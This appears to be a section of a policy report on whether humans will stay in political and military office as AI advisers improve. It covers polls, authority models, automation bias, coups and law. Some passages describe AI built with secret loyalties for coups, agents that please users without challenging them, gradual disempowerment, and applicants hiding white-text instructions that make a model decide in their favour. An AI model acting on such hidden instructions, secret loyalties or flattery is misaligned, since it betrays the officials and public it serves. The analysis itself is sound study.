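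Fulay and colleagues presented the decision as the majority's choice, not the AI's, so the results are better evidence about how machines can support a vote than about whether people would accept a machine in place of one. The results also show how a government could misuse such a system. The researchers showed supporters and opponents opposite outcomes and selected the profiles each person saw to match that person's outcome. The display increased trust even though the result was invented, so a rise in trust does not prove that a process has become fairer or more accurate.

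### Soldiers and weapons

A 2015 American experiment on autonomous weapons tested more directly whether people accept machines that perform better. Support was 61% when the weapons were described as protective and more effective, and 41% otherwise, according to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies. The claim about performance raised support by 20 points, although almost four in ten people still did not support the weapons.

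*Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* points out that American experiments may overstate this willingness because they often describe attacks on terrorists. People who would let a machine attack a terrorist camp might want a human to decide on a strike in a crowded city, where a mistake could kill many civilians.

*AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) discusses a study that compared AI with human analysts in decisions about strikes. According to a commenter's summary below the post, people's preference for human analysts weakened when they knew more about the information the AI had used. This would fit Wuttke and colleagues' finding that secrecy makes people feel powerless. The commenter also notes that people who felt vengeful towards the enemy were more likely to approve strikes, so approval does not always reflect a judgment of the analyst's competence.

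Soldiers' opinions matter differently from the public's because soldiers have to work with the system. In one experiment, 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, tried to identify a target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The cadets were better than members of the public at judging when to trust the algorithm. Cadets have not yet commanded anyone, but the result suggests that military education can make people better at using an algorithm's advice.

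Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* describes a survey experiment in which nearly 100 older officers each rated their trust in nine randomly generated military systems. The systems varied in their use, outcomes and oversight. Overall, the officers were sceptical. Related research on American officers has found that they can support adopting a system they do not trust. A general who doubts a piece of software might therefore still order staff to use it, for instance because an enemy already has something similar. Wide use of a machine in an army is thus poor evidence that its users accept its decisions.

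None of these experiments tests how people judge a leader who overrules a machine. Voters might admire a minister who rejects an AI's flood plan, or blame her more if the town then floods. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same account of the flood and the AI's advice, changing only whether the minister followed the advice. They could run a similar test with a general who rejects a recommended target. If people blamed leaders much more for errors made against the machine's advice, leaders would have a strong incentive to follow it, even if the public still wanted a human in charge.

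### How the effects compare

The table gives the main results in standard deviations. The figures for Jungherr and Rauchfleisch and for Engel and colleagues use the spread implied by their published data, and the conversions of the two results reported in percentage points are approximate. The experiments measured different things, so the sizes are only roughly comparable.

| What changed | Outcome | Effect in standard deviations | Source |
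|---|---|---|---|
| AI does a person's task | Interest in taking part | −0.15 | Jungherr and Rauchfleisch |
| AI does a person's task | Rated quality of discussion | −0.22 | Jungherr and Rauchfleisch |
| AI provides a faster service | Trust in government | +0.36 | Wuttke and colleagues |
| AI provides a faster service | Sense of losing control | +0.25 | Wuttke and colleagues |
| A warning accompanies the benefits | Sense of losing control | +0.84 to +0.89 | Wuttke and colleagues |
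| Experts praise AI | Support for AI in building enforcement | About +0.3 | Margalit and Raviv |
| Autonomous weapons seem protective and more effective | Support for the weapons | About +0.5 | Biały and colleagues |
| A vote replaces random choice | Tax paid | About +0.4 to +0.8 | Engel and colleagues |
| Losers see and hear other participants | Trust in the outcome | +0.71 | Fulay and colleagues |

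Several findings suggest that people accept machines' decisions more readily when the machines perform well. Telling people that a machine was involved lowered their trust by less than a faster service raised it, and the drop nearly disappeared among people who thought AI was useful and safe. Claims that AI is accurate or effective increased support, even among sceptics and even for weapons. If these effects carried over to government, a moderate lead in performance over humans might outweigh the average person's reluctance. That would fit Susskind's doubt that people's preference for a human process is absolute.

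People felt less in control when AI improved the service, which is the best evidence that something besides performance matters. Fulay and colleagues' results also support this, since trust rose without a better outcome. In both cases, people may want decisions that they can understand, challenge and reverse, which a machine could in principle allow, so neither result shows that they want a *human* ruler as such. The resistance to AI in parole decisions is more likely to reflect a fixed preference for humans, but it could also reflect how serious mistakes would be.

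Most of this evidence comes from routine administration, which differs from political office. Nearly everyone wants a faster tax refund, but a minister often has to choose between people who want different things. If a machine sacrificed a village to save a town, the villagers might never agree that it had performed well. They would need some other reason to accept its decision, such as a fair hearing or a vote.

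A better experiment would ask people about flood plans and randomly vary whether a minister or a machine chooses them, whether 70% or 90% of the decider's past choices turned out well, and whether residents can get a decision reversed. If people preferred a machine with a 90% record to a minister with a 70% record, but preferred the minister when both had 90% records, they would be judging by performance but holding machines to a higher standard. If they held both to the same standard once decisions could be reversed, they would have been objecting to a loss of control. If they still chose the 70% minister over a 90% machine whose decisions they could get reversed, that would be strong evidence that they value human rule for its own sake. Repeating the experiment over several years, as people gained experience of AI in government, would show whether that preference lasts.

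## How an official can keep the post and lose the decision

Even if the public insists on human ministers, humans may not make the decisions. A minister who signs whatever her adviser recommends still has formal authority, the legal right to decide, but effective authority has passed to the adviser. Economists explained in the 1990s how this happens between people, and their model gives a rough idea of what would change if the adviser became much better informed.

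### When advice becomes the decision

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) describe a principal who has the right to decide and an agent who studies the options and recommends one. They mostly discuss firms but also remark that a country's president "really controls only a small number" of the executive branch's decisions.

Suppose a minister has to choose a flood plan. Before she studies the plans, they all look alike to her, and since some would be disastrous, she would rather do nothing than pick one blindly. With probability E, she learns enough to judge alone and chooses the plan she prefers. With probability e, her adviser learns enough to recommend one. If only the adviser knows enough, the minister follows the recommendation, provided their interests are close enough to make this better than doing nothing. If neither knows enough,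 she does nothing. The adviser therefore decides with probability (1 − E)e.

The minister also chooses how hard to study. Let B be the value to her of her preferred plan, and let a measure how far the adviser's interests agree with hers. In the simplest version, a is the probability that both prefer the same plan, and if they differ, the adviser's plan is worth nothing to her. By relying on the adviser she can expect aeB. By learning enough to judge alone she gets B. She should therefore keep studying until a little more effort costs as much as the difference is worth:

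marginal cost of effort = B(1 − ae)

This numerical example assumes that the disutility of effort is BE²/2. The marginal disutility is then BE, so E = 1 − ae. An ordinary adviser might know enough half the time (e = 0.5) and agree with the minister in 80% of cases (a = 0.8). The minister then judges 60% of cases alone, and the adviser decides 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. For an AI adviser with e = 0.98 and a = 0.95, that share is about 91%. These values are illustrative, because nobody has measured e or a for an AI that advises a minister. In the last column, the minister believes that a is 0.95 when it is really 0.6.

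| | Ordinary adviser | Very capable adviser | Very capable adviser, a overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister judges alone | 60% | 7% | 7% |
| Adviser decides | 20% | 91% | 91% |
| Neither knows enough | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| Adviser decides against the minister's real preference | 4% | 5% | 36% |
| Minister's benefit after the cost of effort | 0.58B | 0.93B | 0.61B |

With the very capable adviser, the minister has given up almost all her influence but is much better off by her own measure, because far fewer problems go unsolved and the share of decisions she would have rejected hardly rises. Losing the decision is not a mistake on her part, although voters who elected her for her judgment might still object.

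Aghion and Tirole show that overload can have a similar effect even without AI. If a minister has ten subjects to deal with and the burden of her effort depends on the total across them, she can judge only 6% of cases in each subject herself. An ordinary adviser then decides 47%, and in the other 47% neither of them knows enough to act. A very capable AI would be able to decide most of those remaining cases, which is a good reason for an overloaded minister to want one.

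### Why the human might keep the title

In the full model, the adviser also chooses how hard to work, and works harder when the principal is less likely to overrule him. A company may therefore give a division manager the formal right to decide in order to motivate him. The worked numbers hold e fixed, a simplification that suits software better than people. A program does not work less hard because a minister rejects its plan, so she does not need to give it the formal right to decide as an incentive.

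The minister also has little to gain from using her right to overrule the adviser. The right makes a difference only when both know enough and disagree, which happens with probability E × e × (1 − a), or in 6% of cases with the ordinary adviser and 0.3% with the very capable one. A government could therefore leave her formal authority untouched with almost no loss of efficiency, except where waiting for her signature causes delay. This is a reason for humans to stay in office that doesn't depend on public acceptance, though they would have hardly anything to decide.

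Aghion and Tirole find that a principal checks an agent's proposal only briefly when a decision is urgent, and may not check it at all if she trusts the agent enough. Officers in war are in roughly this position when they have minutes to review a target that may drive away.

### When the adviser's interests differ

The last column of the table shows how much the outcome depends on the minister's estimate of a. She thinks the adviser nearly always agrees with her, so she studies only 7% of cases, and the adviser decides against her real preference in 36%. If she had known that a was 0.6, she would have judged 41% of cases alone and ended up with 0.67B rather than 0.61B.

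That loss is modest only because a bad recommendation in this version does no harm. Suppose instead that it does harm equal to the benefit of a good one. A minister who believes that a is 0.95 then gets 0.28B, about half the 0.52B she would get if she knew the true value of a.

She might notice the problem. In 100 decisions she would judge about seven alone and disagree with the adviser about three times, when she expected to disagree less than once. But to recognize the problem, she has to trust her own judgment when it conflicts with a system that is usually right. The seven cases also have to be typical of the rest. If she studies only routine plans, she will learn little about the unusual ones, where the adviser's priorities differ most from hers.

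Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, gives a reason officials could misjudge a. Companies that sell AI models train them towards certain values, such as honesty and avoiding harm, before any customer uses them. A ministry can change its instructions to the model but usually not this training. Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, calls this "stacked delegation" because the ministry delegates judgment to a system whose limits the vendor has set. A minister can tell a civil servant to give farmers more weight than homeowners, but she may find it harder to get the same change from a model or to check whether it has happened.

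Park tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and a Meta model before and after this value training. One test gave the models 20 choices between two options and described the circumstances in different ways. Training made the Meta model much less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. In another test, models ranked the interests of different groups, and training changed which groups came first but did not make the model neutral. The two commercial models were at least about as rigid as the trained Meta model, but Park could not compare them with untrained versions, so the evidence that training caused their rigidity is weaker.

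The scenarios concerned business decisions, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a ministry. The public should also sometimes want a model to be rigid. If a minister wants to mislead parliament, for example, everyone else is better off with a model that cannot be talked out of honesty.

### Over-reliance and lost skills

The table shows why relying on a good adviser is sensible. Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its record justifies. In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked people to monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Those who had a highly but not perfectly reliable computer aid did worse than those who had none. They missed problems the aid failed to point out, and followed its advice even when other, fully reliable instruments showed the advice was wrong.

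Skill loss makes checking harder even for someone who wants to check. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for finding growths. In procedures done without the tool, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload may explain part of the fall.

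Neither study involved ministers or generals, who have staff to check things for them, so the staff's skills matter more than their own. A minister who can't model a river may have hydrologists who can, but the department may stop hiring them once a machine does the modelling. As Wuttke and colleagues warn, that makes the task harder to take back from the machine.

The model gives a rough estimate of the effect of losing the hydrologists. Suppose that without them, studying a plan takes the minister three times as much effort. If she then discovers that a is really 0.6, she will judge only 14% of cases alone, instead of the 41% she would have judged before. The adviser will still decide 85% of cases, even though she now knows that it often recommends plans she would reject.

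A human may also put in less effort just because a good machine is available. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans 2020) studies this by adapting Aghion and Tirole's model. In the paper's model, the AI belongs to the principal, and the human is the agent. This fits a case where the public is the principal and a minister works for it alongside an AI. The better the AI is, the less the human gains by studying the options, and she may "fall asleep at the wheel". Her effort falls most when the AI has the final say, but it falls even when she has it.

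A mediocre AI can therefore make the principal, here the public, worse off. In the simplest version of the formula, the human keeps the final decision and likes the AI's choices as much as her own. Her own choices give the public 80% of the benefit, B, that it would get from its preferred ones. Without an AI she works as hard as possible, and the public gets 0.80B. An AI that finds the right answer half the time halves her effort and lowers the public's benefit to 0.65B. One that finds it 90% of the time cuts her effort to a tenth but raises the benefit to 0.89B.

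Athey and colleagues find cases where the principal should keep the human working by choosing an AI that is less reliable or whose recommendations annoy her. They present no data and assume a perfectly rational human, so the result is a prediction about incentives, not evidence of automation bias. It suggests that warning officials about bias won't be enough, because even an official without that bias would study less.

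### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame for something a machine mostly controlled. This person shields the technology and the company that made it from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, lost control. They made serious errors, but Elish argues that public accounts concentrated on those errors and paid too little attention to how automation had left the pilots so poorly prepared.

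A minister who judges 7% of cases alone but answers to parliament for all of them could be in a similar position. So could an officer who, with or without AI, approves a target from a faulty record, as happened at Minab. If people keep humans in office so that someone can be punished, this arrangement satisfies them, and it also suits the vendor.

A minister, though, has more choice than a pilot whose autopilot disconnects. She can decide how much to study, which system to buy and whether to keep the hydrologists. It is fair to blame her for these decisions, even if not for a recommendation she could not check. Similarly, Aghion and Tirole report growing support among legal specialists for holding company directors more liable when they have fewer activities to supervise. On that principle, blame would depend partly on how much control a person could have had.

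### The dignified minister

Britain has already separated an office from its decisions. In *The English Constitution* (1867), the journalist Walter Bagehot distinguished the dignified parts of government, such as the Queen, which win people's reverence, from the efficient parts, such as the cabinet, which do the governing. The monarch can still formally refuse assent to a bill, but none has done so since 1708.

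If AI advice became good enough, ministers could become ceremonial figures like the monarch. They would open hospitals, comfort flood victims and sign plans they had not chosen. Public acceptance would then explain why humans held the posts, but polls showing that people want human ministers would not be evidence that humans made the decisions.

Bagehot thought the monarchy was useful partly as a disguise, because it let the real rulers change without inattentive people noticing. A minister who is only a figurehead might depend on the same disguise. The experiment by Wuttke and colleagues suggests that people would object if they knew.

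The monarch's power passed to politicians whom parliament could remove and, later, most adults could vote out. Power that passes from ministers to an AI system may instead end up partly with the company that trains it, which no electorate chose. Or it may end up with nobody in particular, if officials, engineers and the vendor each shape a small part of the advice and none of them decides all of it.

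### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that losses of this kind could add up to a catastrophe in which people lose control of states without any AI system seizing power. Citizens visibly influence a government through elections, but Kulveit and colleagues think that the government's need for its citizens may matter more. It needs them to work, pay taxes, and staff its offices and armies, and it needs most of them to obey the law without being forced.

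AI could remove these needs one at a time. If AI systems produce most of the wealth, a government can tax their owners and has less reason to educate its people or listen to them. If software administers the law, the government needs fewer officials. Elections could continue, and politicians could formally decide everything, while relying on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and how to interpret existing ones. This could happen without anyone planning it, as ministries adopt AI because it is cheaper and countries adopt it because their rivals do.

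Redistribution might not help. A government that taxed AI profits and paid every citizen an income would keep people out of poverty, but they would depend on the government more than it depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that, in an extreme case, people could permanently lose the ability to meet even their basic needs.

The best evidence for the argument comes from rentier states, whose governments get most of their income from sources such as oil. Such governments can often buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and they face less pressure from taxpayers. But Norway was a democracy when it found oil and still is one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government no longer depends on ordinary people's taxes, at least while it still needs those people as workers, officials and soldiers. No government has lost all of these needs at once, so there is no historical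 evidence of what would happen if one did.

Sahoo (2026) simulates a similar process in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*. In the simulation, institutions that keep responding to visible crises lose the people who could plan ahead or challenge an AI's decisions. Human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with common safeguards. The simulation uses no data, so these time ranges follow from its assumptions and are not a forecast.

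Better evidence would come from tracking effective authority over time. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, looking at who benefits from decisions, and finding out whom outsiders try to influence. Counts of overruling are misleading when the subordinates are people, because they may not propose what they expect a superior to reject. The last test may be the most useful for AI. If lobbyists began to spend less on ministers and more on influencing what the ministers' software recommends, that would suggest the software was making the decisions, since lobbyists presumably have a good idea of who decides.

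### Subordinates who can refuse

A leader who wants to seize power illegally, or to keep it after losing an election, needs many other people to go along, and some may refuse. During the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states have needed humans to staff their security forces, so governments have to avoid antagonising these people too much.

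Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state. People who build military systems could also give them secret loyalties, or a small group could gain sole access to AI much more capable than anyone else's.

A coup that depends on fewer people is less likely to be stopped by a refusal. Suppose a coup needs 50 commanders, each has a 5% chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 obey is about 8%. If machines that always obey replace 40 of them, the chance rises to about 60%. These figures only illustrate the direction of the effect, because real officers watch what the others do and a coup may survive one refusal.

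Surveillance has also needed many willing people. According to *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026), the East German secret police, the Stasi, had around 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants near the end of the regime, or about one employee or informant for every 60 of the country's 16 million people. AI could read messages and listen to conversations at a fraction of the cost, with no informants who might change their minds. Page also cites a study of Chinese government purchases, which found that local unrest increased demand for facial recognition technology. Although cameras do not replace soldiers, this is evidence that a government has turned to AI to control dissent.

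A model that reliably refused to help with a coup could be a better safeguard than an army in which 5% of officers would refuse. But *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that AI agents may not readily challenge or reject a request, because developers train them to follow instructions and they tend to please their users. Park's results suggest the opposite, since vendors' training can make some recommendations very hard to change.

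But 50 officers can each decide whether to obey an unlawful order, whereas if one copy of a model obeys, the others probably will too. A government with full control of a model can also retrain it to obey, which is easier than changing an officer's mind. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons suggests that the US government does not want a supplier's restrictions to go further than the law. A leader attempting a coup would have reason to remove any restrictions that remained.

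No one has yet taken over a state by replacing its soldiers with AI, and armies still need very large numbers of people. The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command will have human staff and a human commander. But even if every commander were still human, a sharp fall in the number of people who could refuse an order would be a warning if the same leader controlled the weapons that replaced them. That number is easier to measure than the influence of advice on a minister.

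### AI on the side of elected members

The same technology could also return decisions to elected officials. Many legislators depend on lobbyists for facts and draft laws, and on party leaders for their positions. Schneier and Sanders would rather a legislator turn principles into a bill with a trustworthy AI tool that the legislator controls than with a lobbyist's help. They add that AI would have the opposite effect if legislators' offices used it to write up what party leaders or interest groups wanted.

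In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a good tool makes study less burdensome. Suppose studying a bill is five times as burdensome for an overworked legislator as for the minister in the first example. A lobbyist knows enough in 90% of cases and shares the legislator's preference in half of them. The legislator then judges 11% of cases alone, and the lobbyist decides 80%. If an AI tool reduced the burden to the minister's level, the legislator would judge 55% alone and the lobbyist would decide about 40%.

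This works only if the legislator judges the tool's findings herself. If she copies its summary into her speech, some of the lobbyist's influence passes to the tool instead of to her. It also matters who supplies the tool. The Albanian government, for example, plans to give members of parliament AI assistants, which they might use to decide whether to support that government.

There is evidence that legislatures use AI, but little evidence that it has made their members more independent. Schneier and Sanders report that by the end of 2024, 20% of staff in US state legislatures said they used it and another 40% were considering it. The French government had built a model to help parliament deal with amendments. Neither fact shows whether any member voted differently as a result. To find out, researchers could give AI tools to randomly chosen members and compare how often they and the other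 members copied lobbyists' wording or broke with their leaders.

Citizens may also gain from AI. Page describes an experiment with around 3,000 people in which using AI to look into political questions improved their knowledge and their ability to tell true information from false about as much as ordinary internet searches did. In Brazil, activists launched a project in 2016 whose software, Rosie, searches politicians' expense claims for suspicious ones and publishes the results. The software saves people a great deal of work and doesn't need the politicians' cooperation, which a parliamentary inquiry might.

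### Taking the decision back

The other main reply is that people can reverse delegation. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing over decisions does not by itself disempower people, who may still have effective rights to decide, alternatives to the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Disempowerment is permanent only if people lose every realistic way to reverse it, so anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to show how each of those ways would fail.

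Governments do drop AI systems. Romania's AI councillor stopped responding within two years, but nothing depended on it, so it is weak evidence that a government could drop a system that runs a tax office. The Pentagon's decision to clear eight AI companies for its most secret networks, up from one, is a little more relevant because it makes any single supplier easier to replace, though not AI as a whole.

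Aghion and Tirole's idea of "contingent delegation" helps explain why the legal right to overrule a decision matters less than how hard or expensive it is to use. Sometimes an agent can act without approval and the principal can step in later, but only with difficulty, as when a legislature impeaches a president. A sensible principal then steps in only when the agent's decision would do more harm than stepping in. If it costs £10 million to replace a machine's flood plan after work has started, the minister will put up with any mistake that costs less than that. If the department has since dismissed its hydrologists and the cost has risen to £40 million, she will put up with mistakes four times as large, even though her legal power to overrule the machine is the same.

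## What the law requires of human office-holders, and which safeguards are proposed

The law determines who can be a minister and gives ministers the power to overrule a machine. Most of the relevant rules are older than modern AI. Some control who may hold a post and others control who must make a decision, but very few deal with an official who always follows a machine's advice.

### Who may hold a post

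Many constitutions exclude machines almost by accident. The US Constitution requires a member of the House of Representatives to be a "Person" who is at least 25 and has been a citizen for seven years. British law requires MPs to be at least 18 and to have a qualifying citizenship. The drafters wanted to exclude young people and foreigners, and did not consider software. Albania's rule that ministers must be natural persons excluded Diella more directly, although lawyers normally use that term to distinguish humans from companies.

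Germany's Basic Law covers everyone who exercises public power, because Article 20 derives all state authority from the people. Engel explains that a decision ideally needs both substantive and personal legitimacy. For substantive legitimacy, its content must be traceable to the legislature, so any interference with freedom or property needs explicit permission in a statute. Personal legitimacy comes from a chain of appointments that leads back to parliament. A statute could give a machine permission to act, but it is much more doubtful that a minister could "appoint" one, because the chain assumes people who take instructions and answer for what they do. The exception for expert private bodies probably would not help, because those bodies also consist of people.

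Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed fully automated decisions only if a legal provision permits them and they involve no discretion or margin of judgement. A program can therefore calculate a fee from a fixed scale, but it can't decide alone whether a family in difficulty deserves an exemption. Schneier similarly separates questions of fact from questions about the right thing to do, but the German rule also leaves hard factual judgements to people.

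### Who has to make the decision

In common-law countries, where judges develop much of the law case by case, the limits come largely from rules on delegation. British courts accept that ministers can't decide everything in person. In *Carltona* (1943), the Court of Appeal treated a civil servant's decision to requisition a food company's factory as the minister's own, because the minister answered for it to parliament. A department might try to extend this reasoning to decisions made by software. But the official in *Carltona* had exercised judgement, so the case is a weak precedent for a decision that no person considered.

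Ministers also may not let someone else decide for them. In *Lavender* (1970), the housing minister refused a company permission to dig gravel from farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The High Court quashed the decision because the agriculture minister had in effect made it. By the same reasoning, a minister with a policy of always following an AI's recommendation would probably be acting unlawfully, even if she signed every decision herself.

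This would be difficult to prove. The minister in *Lavender* had stated his policy in the decision letter, which a more careful minister would not do. American law has the same problem. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), a dispute over stockyard prices, the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the agriculture secretary had to consider the evidence himself. When the case returned in 1941, the court ruled that judges should not question the secretary about how he reached his decision. American officials therefore must consider the evidence, but courts rarely check whether they did.

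Australian law shows how easily a legislature can remove such a requirement. A tax official entered details into a template, and a computer produced a letter that seemed to offer a taxpayer called Pintarich a reduced settlement. In 2018 a majority of the Federal Court held that the letter was not a decision, because no person had gone through the mental process of reaching one. Yet the Migration Act already let the immigration minister arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions, and treated those decisions as the minister's own even though no human had made them.

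### European rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most for governments, because a parliament can use it to let ministries automate such decisions.

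A decision can fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if an official signs it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored people automatically, and banks decided whether to lend to them. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The court thus considered effective authority as well as who had the last word. A welfare office whose staff nearly always follow a score could face the same argument. But Article 22 protects individuals from decisions about them, so it would not apply to a minister who let a machine choose a flood plan for a whole river.

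The EU's AI Act has a broader rule on oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess claims for public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard the system's output and stop the system. For some uses of biometric identification, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act does not list advice to ministers among its high-risk uses, and it excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

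The Act entered into force in August 2024, and Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists. On that timetable, welfare offices do not yet have to comply.

Even then, an overseer may not see everything the machine reads. Engel describes applicants who hide an instruction in white text on a white background, telling a language model to decide in their favour. The supervising official sees only a blank space, and could follow every step of a review and still miss the instruction, unless the software first converted each document into plain text visible to both the official and the model.

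### Commanders and their weapons

Military law holds commanders responsible for what their forces do. In 1945 an American military commission sentenced General Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for failing to control Japanese troops who had killed thousands of civilians in the Philippines, and the US Supreme Court refused to intervene. Under the modern version of command responsibility in Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, commanders are criminally liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The United States, Russia, China and Israel are not parties to the treaty, though American military law has a similar doctrine.

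This doctrine is hard to apply to machines because it makes a commander liable for another person's crime. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, which a program presumably lacks. If software mistakes a school for a barracks and nobody meant to hit a school, there may be no crime that the commander failed to prevent. Prosecutors would then have to show that the commander's own conduct was criminal, for example because he used a system he knew could not tell schools from barracks. Under current law, keeping human generals in command so that someone can be punished therefore works only partly, because it does not guarantee that anyone can be.

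The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Department of Defense directive rather than a statute. *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revised text to reporters, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it did not prohibit any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not explain what level of judgement is appropriate or who determines it. The revision also replaced "shall", which lawyers read as a duty, with "will". A Pentagon official attributed the change to the department's style guide.

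The directive's procedural rules are stricter. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review for urgent military need. Some systems are exempt, including operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships against incoming missiles.

Software such as Maven, which recommends targets but does not fire, seems to fall outside the directive, which excludes systems that are not weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the whole chain of software from finding a target to striking it should count as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. Under the current definition, the rule on human judgement may not cover the software that most influences which targets commanders choose.

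It is also hard to tell how well the Pentagon follows its own rules. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the review. A congressional watchdog reported in October 2026 that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons, did not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines (Eisner, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

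### The rewriting of Directive 3000.09

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), is meant to speed up the military's adoption of AI while respecting the chain of command. According to CSIS, the directive had never been on a fixed revision cycle. A week after the order, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary with concerns that a rapid update could shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement over force.

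Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that Trump's national security AI memorandum places accountability for AI in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. The relevant clause makes commanders answer for obligations on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, but does not mention mistaken strikes. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, but Kane and Chaudhry point out that it names no office to ensure this and directs no funding to it. Since January, a Pentagon board has been able to waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not set by statute.

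Congress could make the rule harder to waive by putting it into a statute. The Senate Armed Services Committee included such a provision in its draft of the annual defence bill in June, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but makes it somewhat more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. In late October the bill's final content was still undecided, and the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was urging Congress to include strong limits.

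### Nuclear weapons

The decision to use nuclear weapons is the one states have gone furthest to reserve for humans. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France declared that they would keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to such decisions. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither statement is a treaty or includes any means of verification, and Russia has not joined either.

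A government can also withdraw such commitments quietly. A framework issued with a 2024 Biden memorandum barred American agencies from removing a human from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. EPIC, a Washington privacy group, explains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that NSPM-11 rescinded and replaced that memorandum. NSPM-11 also rescinds the "associated guidance", which appears to include the nuclear rule. This does not mean that the administration wants to automate a launch, since other policies may still forbid it.

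The Senate draft would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association notes that it would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, though a separate bill proposed doing so. Under the draft, a president could lawfully make the launch decision alone while choosing from a list of targets drawn up by software, with a few minutes to read it.

### Whether the law is acceptance written down

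Legislatures can change most of these rules, but the table shows that some are harder to change than others. The rules may therefore be an unreliable record of what the public accepts.

| Rule | What it reserves for people | What it takes to change |
|---|---|---|
| Basic Law, Article 20 | Public power must come from the people | No amendment may touch the principle, though courts could reinterpret what it requires |
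| US Constitution | Seats in Congress and the presidency | Two thirds of both houses of Congress and 38 of 50 states |
| GDPR Article 22 and AI Act Article 14 | Some decisions about individuals, and oversight of high-risk systems | A Commission proposal and agreement between the European Parliament and the member states |
| British and Australian rules on delegation | Actual consideration of a decision | An ordinary act of parliament |
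| Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate" judgement over force | The Pentagon's own decision |
| Declarations on nuclear weapons | The decision to use them | A change of policy by any one government |

Eligibility rules are poor evidence of what people think of machines, since the Americans who restricted Congress to persons in 1787 weren't rejecting artificial legislators. These rules could still keep humans in office after the public had changed its mind. Thirteen states can block a change to the US Constitution, and the 13 least populous have less than 5% of the country's population. While those states refused to ratify an amendment, the law would be a ground for human office separate from public legitimacy and technical capability.

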